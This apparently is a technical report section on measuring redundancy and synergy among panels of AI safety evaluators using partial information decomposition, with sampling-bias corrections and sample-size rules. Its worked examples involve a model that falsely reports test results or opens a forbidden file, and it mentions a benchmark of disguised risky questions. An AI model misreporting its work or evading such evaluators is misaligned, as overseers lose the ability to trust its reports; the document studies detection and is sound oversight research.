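Here $I_\cap(\alpha;Y)$ is the redundancy of the groups in label $\alpha$, and the sum runs over the labels below $\alpha$. The calculation starts with {A}{B}{C} at the bottom and works upwards.

The labels {A}{B}{C}, {A}{B} and {A}{C} lie below {A}{BC}. In the example, the reviewer shares 1 bit with the two records combined and nothing with either record alone, so the three lower atoms are zero and {A}{BC} is 1 − 0 = 1 bit. The developer could drop the reviewer, or drop one or both records, but could not drop both the reviewer and a record.

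In that example every non-negative measure gives the same answer. Usually the choice of measure still matters. Suppose a judge C joins judges A and B from the previous section, also with 10 per cent errors of each kind and errors independent of theirs given the label. One judge provides 0.531 bits, any two provide 0.742 and all three provide 0.862. MMI extends easily to this case: the redundancy of a label is the smallest amount of information that any of its groups provides. Van Santen and colleagues also construct a non-negative decomposition that gives every evaluator the largest unique information possible. The two divide the 0.862 bits as follows, and all other atoms are zero:

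| | Any one judge | Any two, but no single judge | Unique to each judge | Only all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMI | 0.531 | 0.211 | 0 | 0.120 |
| Largest unique information | 0.411 | 0.091 | 0.120 | 0 |

In both rows, any two judges together provide information that no single judge does. This information is synergistic, but it survives the loss of any one judge. That is possible only with three or more evaluators, because synergy between two always disappears when one fails.

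### Why ten evaluators are too many

Each group of evaluators supplies one equation, because the information it provides must equal the sum of the atoms available to it. Van Santen and colleagues compare the number of equations with the number of atoms:

| Evaluators | Atoms | Equations | Values left undetermined |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| 3 | 18 | 7 | 11 |
| 4 | 166 | 15 | 151 |
| 5 | 7,579 | 31 | 7,548 |
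| 6 | 7,828,352 | 63 | 7,828,289 |

For five yes/no evaluators and a yes/no label, the 7,579 atoms would all have to come from a table of 64 frequencies.

The number of atoms is a Dedekind number minus two. Dedekind numbers count the collections of groups in which no group contains another, and they are very hard to compute. Jäkel (2023) presented an algorithm for the ninth in *A computation of the ninth Dedekind Number*, and *$\theta(p_c,{\mathbb Z}^d)=0?$* (2026) still gives nine as the number of known values. The tenth has a simple lower bound. Ten evaluators form 252 groups of five, and no group of five contains another, so any selection of these groups is a valid label for an atom. This gives about $2^{252}$ labels, or roughly $7 \times 10^{75}$, which is too many for any computer to list or to calculate an atom for each.

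MMI is a partial exception. Van Santen and colleagues show that it places all the information on a single chain of labels, so a panel of ten evaluators has at most 1,023 non-zero atoms, and a short program can find them. But this works only because MMI depends solely on how much information each group provides.

### Properties that cannot hold together

In 2014, Rauh and colleagues proved that, with three or more sources (here, evaluators), no redundancy measure can satisfy Williams and Beer's three axioms, keep every atom non-negative and also have the identity property. The first axiom is that the order of the sources must not matter. The second is that the redundancy of a single source with itself must equal its mutual information with the target. The third is that adding a source must never increase redundancy, and must leave it unchanged if the new source contains one already present.

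The reviewer and the two records show why, if the target now specifies what the report claimed, whether the tests passed and whether the report is false. Any two of these facts determine the third, so the target has four equally likely values and an entropy of 2 bits. Each evaluator provides 1 bit. Any two evaluators are statistically independent and together amount to a copy of the target, so by the identity property they share no information about it. But three separate bits would exceed the target's 2 bits, so if no atom is negative, some of the evaluators must overlap, which contradicts the identity property.

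Matthias, Makkeh and colleagues (2025) re-examined this proof in *Novel Inconsistency Results for Partial Information Decomposition*. They found that it needs the identity property only for independent sources and doesn't need the rule that adding a source never increases redundancy. It does need the assumption, unstated in the original proof, that renaming a variable's values changes nothing.

In *The Whole Is Less than the Sum of Parts*, Lyu, Clark and Raviv (2025) keep Williams and Beer's axioms and the identity property for independent sources. They also require the decomposition for part of a panel to agree with the decomposition for the whole panel, so adding judge C can split the information A and B share but can't change the total. Under these requirements, the atoms in the example above add up to 3 bits, although the panel provides only 2.

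They compare this with a panel whose target consists of three independent bits. Each evaluator holds one of the bits, and the other two can reconstruct it together. The atoms are the same as before, with 1 bit each for {A}{BC}, {B}{AC} and {C}{AB}, but the total is now 3 bits. In a longer paper, *Multivariate Partial Information Decomposition* (2025), they conclude that no formula could recover the total from the atoms under these premises.

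Matthias and colleagues also prove a contradiction involving the chain rule. It arises with only two sources and doesn't involve the identity property. Under the chain rule, redundancy about a two-part target equals redundancy about the first part plus redundancy about the second part once the first is known. For example, the sources could be the two records B and C, and the two parts of the target could be the report's claim and whether the report is false.

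- If the claim comes first, the records share nothing about it, because the log is independent of the claim. Once the claim is known, B has nothing to add, so again they share nothing. The total is 0 bits.
- If falsehood comes first, neither record alone provides anything about it. Once it is known, each record determines the claim, so they share 1 bit.

The order of the two parts should not matter, but it does when a measure has both the chain rule and non-negative atoms. Allowing negative atoms isn't enough to fix this, because a measure that keeps the chain rule and ignores the order must still violate one of two more basic requirements: that a source with no information about the target shares none, or that two sources which each determine the target share all of it.

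Every measure therefore gives something up, and the cost to a study of evaluators depends on what that is:

| Property given up | Cost to a study of evaluators | Measures that give it up |
|---|---|---|
| Identity property | Logs of unrelated misconduct can count as redundant | $I_{\min}$, MMI |
| Non-negative atoms | Atoms are no longer shares of a total, and negative ones need an explanation | $I_{\text{ccs}}$ |
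| Invariance to renaming | Results can change when the developer relabels or reorders the kinds of misconduct | A measure that Matthias and colleagues build for their proof |
| Chain rule | Redundancy about whether a transcript is unsafe, plus redundancy about the kind of misconduct, need not equal redundancy about both | $I_{\min}$, BROJA |
| Atoms that sum to the total | "Half of what the panel reveals is redundant" has no clear meaning | Kolchinsky's decomposition |

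Matthias and colleagues consider invariance to renaming the hardest property to give up, because uncertainty depends on how likely the possibilities are, not what they are called. They also argue against giving up the sums, because if the atoms available from judge A don't add up to the information A provides, at least one of them can't mean what its name implies. The identity property seems the easiest to give up when the label is simply safe or unsafe, since the two-bit copy can't arise then. All the counterexamples here use targets with at least four values, and Matthias and colleagues note that their theorems leave open whether a measure could have all the properties on a restricted class of cases. The conflict is a greater concern for studies that try to predict the kind of misconduct.

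### Pairs, triples and merged groups

The simplest substitute for a full decomposition is to analyze the evaluators two or three at a time. Ten evaluators form 45 pairs and 120 triples.

Analyzing evaluators only in pairs can miss both redundancy and synergy. In the first example of this section, the two records together could replace the reviewer, but the reviewer seems indispensable because it has 1 bit of unique information when paired with either record. Pairwise analysis also misses any synergy that requires three evaluators. If a label is true exactly when an odd number of three independent yes/no records are true, every pair provides 0 bits about the label and all three together provide 1 bit. Analyzing triples would reveal this synergy but miss the same pattern among four records.

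Merging evaluators into groups keeps the whole panel in view. For two groups $G$ and $H$ that have no member in common, the co-information is

$$C_{G,H} = I(G;Y) + I(H;Y) - I(G,H;Y)$$

and all the two-source measures apply as before. A developer might compare each judge with the rest of the panel, which takes only ten comparisons for ten judges.

Merging can make redundancy and synergy cancel, as Van Santen and colleagues show with a case that translates easily into evaluators. Suppose that the target records two things: whether the model opened a forbidden file and whether its report on the tests is false. Evaluator A reads the transcript and notes whether the model opened the file and what the report claims. B is a file log, and C is a log of the test results. The file access, the claim and the test result are independent, and each is equally likely to go either way. A and B both provide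 the bit about the file, so their co-information is +1. A and C must combine to reveal a false report, so theirs is −1. When B and C are merged, A provides 1 bit, the merged group provides 1 bit and all three provide 2 bits:

$$C_{A,BC} = 1 + 1 - 2 = 0$$

Hi-Fi would assign zero redundancy and zero synergy between A and the rest of the panel, but every non-negative decomposition must contain at least 1 bit of each.

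Hi-Fi results for different groupings of the same panel often can't all be parts of one decomposition. Van Santen and colleagues generated random distributions and checked whether any single non-negative decomposition could agree with Hi-Fi on every comparison between one source and a group of others. No such decomposition existed for 21 to 79 per cent of the three-source distributions, depending on how they were generated, or for 51 to 100 per cent of those with four sources. None existed for 70 per cent of the distributions with three correlated yes/no sources whose effects on the log-odds of the target added up.

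MMI has a different problem with merged groups. It gives a judge no unique information whenever the rest of the panel together provides at least as much information as the judge does, which is nearly always the case in a large panel. Van Santen and colleagues point to a study of symptom networks that merged each symptom's competitors and reported almost no unique information. MMI would produce that result whatever the symptoms had in common, as long as the merged group was informative enough.

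### Single numbers for a whole panel

Some summaries of a decomposition can be calculated without knowing the atoms. Gutknecht, Rosas and colleagues (2025) call them *Shannon observables*, in a paper of that name, because they depend only on entropies and are the same under every PID whose atoms add up correctly. One of them is the redundancy-synergy index, which extends co-information to $n$ evaluators:

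$$\text{RSI} = \sum_{i=1}^{n} I(X_i;Y) - I(X_1,\dots,X_n;Y)$$

For the three judges, the index is 3 × 0.531 − 0.862 = 0.731 bits. Gutknecht and colleagues worked out how the index weights the atoms. Information that $k$ evaluators each provide on their own has weight $k-1$, and information that no single evaluator provides has weight −1, however many evaluators are needed to obtain it.

They also introduce a dual index, based on what the panel would lose if one evaluator disappeared:

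$$\text{DRSI} = I(X_1,\dots,X_n;Y) - \sum_{i=1}^{n} I(X_i;Y|X_{-i})$$

where $X_{-i}$ stands for all the evaluators except $X_i$. A positive value guarantees that some information survives the loss of any one evaluator, and a negative value guarantees that some depends on at least two particular evaluators (in both cases if no atom is negative). For the three judges the dual index is 0.862 − 3 × 0.120 = 0.501 bits.

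Dividing each sum by the total information gives two averages that are easier to interpret. On average, a piece of the judges' information is available from 1.85 judges individually, and 0.42 judges are each essential to it. Both decompositions of the three judges above give the same averages, although their atoms differ. The second average, which Gutknecht and colleagues call vulnerability, has some experimental support. When they disabled single neurons in small image classifiers, the neurons that contributed more to vulnerability tended to cause larger drops in accuracy (a rank correlation of 0.72).

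O-information is another popular summary, but it has no target. It treats all $m$ variables alike:

$$\Omega = (m-2)\,H(X_1,\dots,X_m) + \sum_{j=1}^{m}\left[H(X_j) - H(X_{-j})\right]$$

A positive value means that redundancy dominates, and a negative value means that synergy dominates. If the label is one of the variables, O-information equals the O-information of the evaluators alone plus the dual index. The first term does not depend on the label. For example, if half the transcripts were long and three judges all flagged exactly those transcripts, the judges would have an O-information of 1 bit, even if length were unrelated to the safety label.

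Lyu and colleagues propose a summary that avoids the lattice altogether. It compares the real panel with a hypothetical one whose members have the same individual error rates but err independently given the label:

$$\text{TSE} = I(X_1,\dots,X_n;Y) - I(X'_1,\dots,X'_n;Y)$$

They call this the total synergistic effect and write $X'_i$ for the hypothetical evaluators. It is zero for the three judges with independent errors. If the judges always erred on the same transcripts, it would be 0.531 − 0.862 = −0.331 bits, because the panel would lose 0.331 bits of information to their shared errors. A value of zero doesn't mean that evaluators have nothing in common, as the three independent judges show.

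The summaries give quite different pictures of the cases in this section (all values in bits, with the label included in O-information):

| Panel | Total information | RSI | Dual index | O-information | TSE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three judges, independent errors | 0.862 | 0.731 | 0.501 | 0.731 | 0 |
| Reviewer and two records | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Transcript reader, file log and test log | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
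| Odd number of three records | 1 | −1 | −2 | −2 | 1 |
| Three judges that flag length | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

In the third row, the redundancy about the file and the synergy about the false report cancel in three of the four summaries. Gutknecht and colleagues give a similar case with four sources, in which both of their averages equal 1, as they would if one source had provided everything. They remedy this by calculating the averages separately for subsets that the researcher has reason to suspect. In the third row, the RSI is +1 for the transcript reader and the file log, and −1 for the transcript reader and the test log.

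None of these summaries needs a Dedekind number of terms. For ten evaluators, the RSI and the dual index each require eleven mutual information terms. But at least one of those terms involves the whole panel. If the evaluators and the label are all yes/no, that term depends on the frequencies of 2,048 combinations of verdicts and label.

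## How many samples the estimates need

The examples so far used known probabilities. A developer has only counts from a finite set of transcripts. The simplest approach, the plug-in estimate, treats the observed frequencies as the true probabilities. The resulting estimates of information are too high on average, and the bias is usually largest for synergy.

### Information from coin flips

Suppose a judge ignores the transcripts and flips a coin for each one. With 50 unsafe and 50 safe transcripts, the plug-in estimate of its information is zero only if it flags equally many of each. If it flags 28 unsafe transcripts and 22 safe ones, the estimate is 0.010 bits. The estimate is the same if the counts are reversed, because mutual information ignores the direction of a relationship. Chance differences in either direction push the estimate up, so averaging over repeated experiments leaves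 a systematic error, called the limited-sampling bias.

Panzeri and Treves (1996), in *Analytical estimates of limited sampling biases in different information measures*, give its size for large samples, extending a calculation from the 1950s. If the label has $S$ values, the evaluator has $R$ possible outputs and every output can occur with every label, the bias in bits is approximately

$$\frac{(S-1)(R-1)}{2N\ln 2}$$

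where $N$ is the number of transcripts. For two evaluators read together, $R$ is the number of combinations of their outputs, so a pair always has a larger bias than either of its members. The table applies the formula to two evaluators whose outputs are random and to a yes/no label. The true value of every entry is zero.

| Output of each evaluator | Each alone, 100 transcripts | The pair, 100 transcripts | Each alone, 1,000 transcripts | The pair, 1,000 transcripts |
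|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes or no | 0.007 | 0.022 | 0.001 | 0.002 |
| A score from 1 to 4 | 0.022 | 0.108 | 0.002 | 0.011 |

With 100 transcripts, the two random scorers appear to provide a total of 0.043 bits when measured separately and 0.108 bits when measured together. Their co-information is therefore −0.065 bits, so any non-negative PID must attribute at least 0.065 bits of synergy to them, even though their scores are random.

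The formula changes if some outputs never occur with some labels. Writing $R_y$ for the number of outputs that can occur with label $y$, the general version is

$$\frac{\sum_y R_y - R - (S-1)}{2N\ln 2}$$

In the exclusive-or example, two of the four combinations of records occur with false reports and the other two with honest ones, so the numerator is 2 + 2 − 4 − 1 = −1. The bias is about −0.007 bits for 100 randomly sampled reports. In practice, a developer doesn't know which combinations are possible. Panzeri and Treves warn that counting only the combinations that have occurred underestimates the bias when data are scarce, while counting every combination can overestimate it.

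### Why synergy suffers most

Lorenz, Engel and colleagues (2026), in *Sampling bias corrections for discrete and Gaussian partial information decompositions*, studied how the bias spreads over the parts of a PID. They simulated pairs of neurons (the sources) responding to one of several stimuli (the target), usually four. Each neuron's spike count was the sum of two random components: a private one, whose average depended on the stimulus, and one that both neurons shared. They adjusted the strength of each component and how similarly the neurons responded to produce four scenarios: one that contained every part of the PID, one with high redundancy, one with high synergy and one with almost none of either.

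They sorted each neuron's counts into $R$ bins of roughly equal size. Since they had chosen the probabilities, they could calculate the true value of each part and compare it with the average plug-in estimate from 100 simulated datasets. They used BROJA for most of this work and confirmed the results with $I_{\min}$ and MMI.

The synergy bias grew as $SR^2/N$, while the redundancy bias grew at most as $SR/N$. Moving from yes/no verdicts to ten-point scores would therefore multiply the synergy bias by about 25 and the redundancy bias by at most about 5. The combined bias of the two unique parts was usually between the synergy and redundancy biases.

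Estimating the joint information requires a table with $S \times R^2$ cells, one for each combination of label and two outputs. Each evaluator's separate information needs only $S \times R$ cells, so each cell has many more samples. BROJA's synergy is the joint information minus $I^*$, the least joint information consistent with the two smaller tables. Lorenz and colleagues conjectured that the bias of $I^*$ would be about as small as the bias of the joint information for a pair whose errors are independent given the label, and their simulations supported this. Subtracting $I^*$ therefore removes little of the bias in the joint information, and most of that bias remains in the synergy.

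Hi-Fi behaves differently because its redundancy is the positive part of the co-information, in which the joint information is subtracted. When the true co-information is clearly positive, a plug-in estimate of this redundancy therefore tends to be too low, and the estimates of the unique parts too high. A developer who uses Hi-Fi to look for shared blind spots would tend to underestimate them.

With BROJA or MMI, the uneven bias can reverse a conclusion. Suppose two evaluators score transcripts from 1 to 4. Each provides 0.05 bits about a yes/no label, and the pair provides 0.07 bits. Under MMI, the redundancy is 0.05 bits and the synergy is 0.02. Adding the expected bias to each quantity gives roughly these plug-in estimates:

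| Transcripts | Redundancy | Synergy |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.072 | 0.107 |
| 150 | 0.064 | 0.078 |
| 1,000 | 0.052 | 0.029 |
| True values | 0.050 | 0.020 |

Lorenz and colleagues found such a reversal in recordings from the auditory cortex of mice. The average session had 140 trials, the target was whether a tone was high or low, and each neuron's activity had three levels. The plug-in estimates showed more synergy than redundancy, but with every correction method the estimates showed more redundancy than synergy. The same reversal occurred in monkey recordings that had more than 43,000 samples per session. The target in those recordings had 399 values, and the true synergy was tiny.

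In three sets of single-neuron recordings, the plug-in estimate of synergy exceeded the corrected value by about 60, 200 and 800 per cent, whereas the correction hardly changed the redundancy. Averaging over many pairs does not remove this bias. The mouse study had 6,209 pairs of neurons, which made the average very precise but no closer to the true value.

The bias is also larger when evaluators are less informative, because their outputs spread over more of the possible combinations. Weak evaluators therefore need the most care, and their combined value is also the hardest to judge by eye.

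### Three corrections for discrete outputs

Lorenz and colleagues developed three corrections for evaluators and targets that take a limited number of values. Each correction estimates the bias in the information each evaluator gives separately about the target, the information they give jointly, and the synergy. The redundant and unique parts then follow from the usual three equations, so the corrected parts still sum to the corrected joint information.

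Quadratic extrapolation uses the fact that the bias shrinks predictably as the sample grows. The procedure is to compute the quantity on all the data, split the data at random into halves and then quarters, and compute the average for each size. It then fits a curve of the form

$$I_N = I_\infty + \frac{a}{N} + \frac{b}{N^2}$$

and takes $I_\infty$, the value for an infinite sample, as the corrected estimate. With these three sizes, the fit reduces to

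$$I_\infty = \frac{8\,I_N - 6\,I_{N/2} + I_{N/4}}{3}$$

For the two random scorers, the expected estimate of joint information is 0.027 bits with 400 transcripts, 0.054 with 200 and 0.108 with 100. It doubles each time the number of transcripts halves, so extrapolating to unlimited transcripts gives zero. Real estimates scatter around these averages. Lorenz and colleagues repeated the splitting 20 times and averaged the results.

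In shuffle subtraction, the developer keeps each transcript's pair of outputs together but reassigns the labels at random, which removes the relationship between outputs and label. Any information still measured is an artefact, and its average over many shuffles (20 in the study) is the estimated bias. Riedl and Rosas mention that studies of synergy in groups of language-model agents often correct their scores in a similar way, against a permuted baseline.

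Shuffling works only if the estimates for informative and uninformative evaluators have the same bias, and often they don't. In the exclusive-or example, shuffling makes all four combinations of records occur with both labels, which gives a bias of +0.022 bits for 100 reports, while the true bias is −0.007 bits. The correction therefore moves the average estimate from 0.993 bits to 0.971, further from the correct value of 1 bit. Panzeri and Treves had already objected that shuffling can badly overestimate the bias when many combinations are impossible.

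When samples were sufficient, quadratic extrapolation usually slightly overestimated the synergy and the joint information, while shuffle subtraction slightly underestimated them. Running both therefore gives a rough range for the synergy. If the synergy is still clearly positive after shuffle subtraction, limited sampling probably doesn't explain it.

The merged correction is a weighted average of the two bias estimates:

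$$\text{Bias} = w\,\text{Bias}_{\text{QE}} + (1-w)\,\text{Bias}_{\text{shuffle}}$$

The weight $w$ rises with the share of the label's entropy that the evaluators account for, because shuffling works better for weak evaluators and extrapolation for strong ones. Lorenz and colleagues fitted the weights separately for each combination of $N$ and $R$, using simulations of neurons where the correct answers were known. The weights may not be the best ones for LLM judges, but this is a minor worry because equal weights did only slightly worse in the simulations.

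### The sample-size rule

All three corrections worked well in the simulations as long as

$$N > 4SR^2$$

or four samples for each cell of the full table. For a yes/no label this gives the following minimums. Lorenz and colleagues state the rule for two sources. The last column replaces $R^2$ with $R^3$, by analogy, because the bias of synergy among three evaluators grows as $SR^3/N$.

| Output levels per evaluator | Two evaluators | Three evaluators |
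|---|---|---|
| 2 | 32 | 64 |
| 3 | 72 | 216 |
| 4 | 128 | 512 |
| 10 | 800 | 8,000 |

A sample that meets the rule is large enough for a bias correction to be trusted, but the correction is still needed. If a sample only just meets the rule, the uncorrected estimate of the joint information about a yes/no label still has a bias of 0.07 to 0.09 bits, however many output levels the evaluators have. In the reversal example, the pair provided less information than that, and the uncorrected estimates were in the wrong order even though 150 transcripts satisfied the rule. Bringing the uncorrected bias below 0.01 bits would take about 1,100 transcripts with four-level scores and more than 7,000 with ten-level scores. The rule is probably also too lenient when unsafe behaviour is rare, because the simulated targets took all their values equally often.

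The merged correction left very small errors throughout the rule's range and often worked beyond it. With 512 samples and as many target values as output levels, corrected estimates were accurate up to six levels, one more than the rule allows. Uncorrected estimates had small errors only at two levels. On the recordings of individual neurons, the corrected results barely changed when the researchers used half of the data. They also fitted a curve that predicts the size of the remaining error from $R^3/N$, which lets others choose a sample size for a given tolerance. However, the corrections are heuristics, and there is no proof of whether the remaining error is upward or downward.

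For three sources, Lorenz and colleagues used MMI, since BROJA has no three-source version. They examined the redundancy shared by all three sources and the synergy available only from all three together, which is the joint information minus that of the best pair. In their discrete test, the target was the sum of three random numbers, wrapped around at $R$, so no pair of sources revealed anything about it. The biases of the synergy and the redundancy differed even more than with two sources, and the corrections again removed most of both.

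They then analyzed magnetoencephalography recordings, which measure the brain's magnetic fields. Thirty people had each viewed tilted patterns in 519 to 864 trials, and the analysis estimated what activity in three visual areas revealed about the angle. The plug-in estimates showed both redundancy and synergy, with more synergy than redundancy. The correction removed almost 17 times as much synergy as it left, and afterwards neither redundancy nor synergy differed significantly from zero.

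### Gaussian estimators

Binning discards detail, and the number of cells grows quickly when a source consists of many measurements, as the activations behind a probe do. If the label and the evaluators' outputs jointly follow a Gaussian distribution, a covariance matrix contains everything that a PID needs. Suppose that the target consists of $d_Y$ numbers and the two evaluators of $d_A$ and $d_B$. For large samples, the bias of the joint information is then about

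$$\frac{d_Y(d_A+d_B)}{2N\ln 2}$$

For two evaluators that each give one score and a single-number target, the bias is 0.014 bits with 100 samples, compared with 0.108 bits for the random scorers with four levels. The bias becomes serious when the sources have many dimensions. In simulations where the target and each source had $d$ dimensions, Lorenz and colleagues found corrected estimates reliable with $N > 12d$ samples.

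Quadratic extrapolation doesn't work here because the Gaussian bias does not follow a simple polynomial in $1/N$, so resampling replaces it. A researcher estimates the covariance matrix from the real data, treats it as the true covariance, and draws artificial samples of the same size from it. The difference between the PID of an artificial sample and the PID of the estimated matrix, averaged over many samples, estimates the bias. Resampling and shuffle subtraction again tended to leave errors of opposite sign, so the merged correction for Gaussian data is their average. In one set of simulations, it reduced the error from several bits to about 0.1 bits or less.

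Venkatesh, Bennett and colleagues (2023), in *Gaussian Partial Information Decomposition*, had proposed the first correction for a Gaussian PID. They knew the bias of the joint information from theory but had no formula for the bias of $I^*$. They assumed that it was the same fraction of $I^*$ as the joint bias was of the joint information:

$$I^*_{\text{corrected}} = I^*\left(1 - \frac{\text{bias of the joint information}}{\text{estimated joint information}}\right)$$

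In their tests with ten-dimensional variables, the corrected values looked unbiased, but they called the method heuristic and said they could not tell how accurate it would be in new settings.

Lorenz and colleagues showed that the assumption fails because $I^*$ has much less bias than the joint information. Suppose the true joint information is 3 bits, each source alone provides 1.5 bits and $I^*$ is 2 bits, so that redundancy and synergy are 1 bit each. If the plug-in estimates are 4 bits for the joint information and 2.3 bits for $I^*$, the older correction reduces both by a quarter. This gives the right joint information but lowers $I^*$ to 1.73 bits, so redundancy and synergy both come out at about 1.27 bits instead of 1. In their simulations, the remaining error reached 30 to 40 per cent of the true joint information and persisted in large samples.

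Two papers from 2026 make Gaussian PIDs much easier to calculate. Sheelo, Golan and Pakman (2026), in *Gaussian BROJA Partial Information Decomposition in Closed Form*, replace BROJA's numerical search with an exact formula. It finds directions in the target along which the two sources can be compared separately. Along each one it divides the uncertainty that source B leaves by the uncertainty that source A leaves, which gives a ratio $\lambda_i$. The unique information of A is

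$$U_A = \frac{1}{2}\sum_i \max(0, \log_2 \lambda_i)$$

and that of B has the same form with $-\log_2\lambda_i$. For instance, let the target consist of two independent severity scores, one for deception and one for sabotage. If A removes three quarters of the variance in the first and none in the second, and B does the reverse, the ratios are 4 and 1/4. Each evaluator then has 1 bit of unique information. The formula is over 100 times faster than earlier methods for high-dimensional data, which helps with corrections that recalculate a PID dozens of times. It is exact for a known covariance matrix, however, and does nothing about the errors in an estimated one.

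In *Closed-Form Gaussian Estimators for Multi-Source Partial Information Decomposition*, Lyu, Clark and Raviv (2026) extend their earlier measures, including the total synergistic effect, to any number of Gaussian sources. For ten single scores, calculating the total requires matrices with only ten rows, but separating the synergy by group size requires one with 1,260 rows. They prove that the estimates converge to the true values as the sample grows, but this again doesn't show how large the error is for a given sample. If the covariance matrix is close to singular, as it would be with two nearly identical judges, they add a small constant to its diagonal to keep the calculation stable.

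Gaussian estimates don't suit a yes/no label well. The Gaussian formula turns a correlation $r$ into $-\tfrac{1}{2}\log_2(1-r^2)$ bits, which has no upper limit, but a yes/no label carries at most 1 bit. Judges A and B from the earlier example provide 0.742 bits together, but the formula gives 1.09. For the exclusive-or, it gives 0 bits instead of 1 because every correlation is zero. Lorenz and colleagues found that Gaussian PIDs of discrete targets could show synergy or redundancy that clearly wasn't there, and that they gave extremely low information for two of their sets of neural recordings.

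Even where a Gaussian model fits, BROJA gives the same result as MMI when the target is a single number, so the weaker evaluator never has unique information. Van Santen and colleagues add that a Gaussian model has no three-way interactions, so any synergy found with one must come from pairwise relations.

A Gaussian estimate is more reasonable when the target is a graded score with a roughly bell-shaped distribution. In the magnetoencephalography data, where the angles came from a Gaussian distribution, the discrete and Gaussian estimates agreed closely after correction. Venkatesh and colleagues also found good agreement for simulated spike counts, but they used a million samples to estimate the covariance matrix.

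### Learned estimators

A third approach trains a model to compress the data before the decomposition. Hourican, Dignum and colleagues (2026) used it in *Scalable partial information decomposition for symptom networks via supervised embeddings* to study how one symptom of depression relates to another in the context of all the rest. They compressed the remaining symptoms into a few categories, chosen to preserve information about the target symptom, and then calculated an ordinary two-source PID. Of the 13 kinds of compression they compared, the best produced synergy values that correlated at 0.92 with the reference values. A correlation that high is good evidence that the method ranks cases correctly, but the values could still all be somewhat too high or too low.

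Compressing verdicts can greatly reduce the bias for a panel of evaluators. Ten yes/no verdicts have 1,024 combinations, and if all of them can occur, the formula gives a bias of 0.74 bits for 1,000 transcripts. The formula is no longer accurate with so few transcripts per combination, so this figure only indicates the scale of the problem. Compressing nine of the verdicts into four categories leaves eight combinations with the tenth verdict and a bias of 0.005 bits.

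Compression adds a new source of error in each direction. It can discard information, and synergy may be lost first if the training procedure uses one verdict at a time. A model that learns its categories from the same transcripts used to calculate the PID can also fit chance patterns, which the bias formula doesn't account for. Fitting the compression on one set of transcripts and calculating the PID on another avoids this second error.

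Other learned methods work directly with continuous data. Liang and colleagues use one to estimate BROJA for general high-dimensional distributions. Venkatesh and colleagues note that the Liang team did not examine bias or compare its estimates with known answers in high dimensions. For yes/no verdicts from two or three evaluators, corrected discrete estimates are the safest choice, because they assume no particular distribution and their errors are the best understood.

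### Checks on an estimate

Artificial data with a known decomposition provide a first test. Van Santen and colleagues list the correct values, in bits, for several systems of two independent random yes/no sources or copies of them:

| Target | Redundancy | Synergy |
|---|---|---|
| Identical to both sources | 1 | 0 |
| Identical to one source, unrelated to the other | 0 | 0 |
| Exclusive-or of the sources | 0 | 1 |
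| AND of the sources | 0 (Hi-Fi), 0.31 (BROJA) | 0.19 (Hi-Fi), 0.50 (BROJA) |
| AND, with one result in ten reversed | 0 (Hi-Fi), 0.15 (BROJA) | 0.12 (Hi-Fi), 0.27 (BROJA) |

In the second system the informative source has 1 bit of unique information. The first four systems expose programming mistakes well but are poor tests for bias. Their targets follow fixed rules, so many combinations never occur, and the bias is small or even negative. The noisy AND is a harder and more realistic test, especially when it has the same number of samples and output levels as the real data.

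Shuffling the labels provides a significance test as well as a correction. A developer can shuffle them 1,000 times and count how often the resulting synergy is at least as large as the observed synergy. This tests whether the evaluators provide any information about the label. To test whether their errors are related, the developer should instead shuffle one evaluator's outputs among transcripts with the same label. This keeps each evaluator's error rates exactly the same, so under BROJA only the synergy changes.

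Ten evaluators form 45 pairs, and if each pair is tested at the usual 5 per cent threshold, about two would look significant by chance. Hourican and colleagues controlled the expected share of false discoveries among their significant results when they tested the links in their networks.

The magnetoencephalography study included a control that needs no shuffling. Brain activity from before a pattern appeared can't contain information about its angle, but the plug-in estimates were above zero, and the corrections removed this bias. An AI developer could run the same check by assigning test conditions at random and scoring the part of each transcript that comes before the conditions differ.

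Confidence intervals taken directly from uncorrected bootstrap values sit too high. The bootstrap, which Venkatesh and colleagues used to study the variance of their estimates, draws new datasets from the original with replacement, and each new dataset adds its own sampling bias to the bias already present. For an uninformative evaluator, the interval will almost always exclude zero, since plug-in information can't be negative. Applying the correction within each bootstrap sample, or using the bootstrap only for the width of the interval, reduces the problem. If several transcripts come from the same task, the developer should resample whole tasks, because transcripts of one task are not independent samples.

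A likelihood-ratio test can show whether the data contain a three-way relation that the pairwise ones don't explain. Van Santen and colleagues define the three-way part, $I^{(3)}$, as the entropy of the most random distribution with the same three pairwise tables minus the entropy of the data. The test statistic is

$$G = 2N\ln 2 \cdot I^{(3)}$$

If there is no three-way relation and the sample is large, $G$ follows a chi-squared distribution with $(S-1)(R_A-1)(R_B-1)$ degrees of freedom. Two yes/no verdicts and a yes/no label give one degree of freedom, so $G$ must exceed 3.84 to be significant at the 5 per cent level. The three-way part must therefore be larger than 0.028 bits with 100 transcripts or 0.003 bits with 1,000.

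A negative result can occur even when there is synergy. The AND gate must have some, but its three-way part is zero because pairwise relations are enough to produce it. The exclusive-or has a three-way part of 1 bit. When some combinations of verdicts and label have very few cases, the chi-squared approximation becomes unreliable, and it is better to simulate many datasets from the fitted pairwise model and compare the observed $G$ with the simulated values.

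## Whether safety evaluation data meet those needs

Several safety benchmarks from 2026 contain enough transcripts to decompose the information from two evaluators, if the evaluators return verdicts or coarse scores. Whether the result is meaningful depends more on where the transcripts and labels came from, and on how rare unsafe behaviour is in deployment, than on the number of transcripts.

### The sample-size rule and the available data

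For a safe/unsafe label and two evaluators with $R$ output levels each, the rule from Lorenz and colleagues requires more than $8R^2$ transcripts. Their simulations used equally common target values, so a sample that met the rule also had about $4R^2$ cases of each value. With real data, it seems prudent to also require about $4R^2$ cases of the rarer label, although the simulations did not test this stricter version.

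| Output levels per evaluator | Transcripts under the rule | Unsafe cases, if half are unsafe | Transcripts that contain as many unsafe cases at a 1% base rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 (yes or no) | 32 | 16 | 1,600 |
| 5 | 200 | 100 | 10,000 |
| 10 | 800 | 400 | 40,000 |
| 100 | 80,000 | 40,000 | 4,000,000 |

C-SafeQA, the largest of the recent datasets, contains four language models' answers to risky questions in Chinese. Some of the questions are asked plainly, but most are disguised by one of 21 methods, such as role-play or encoding. In *Who Judges the Judges?*, Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026) released the dataset with the verdicts of seven automated judges.

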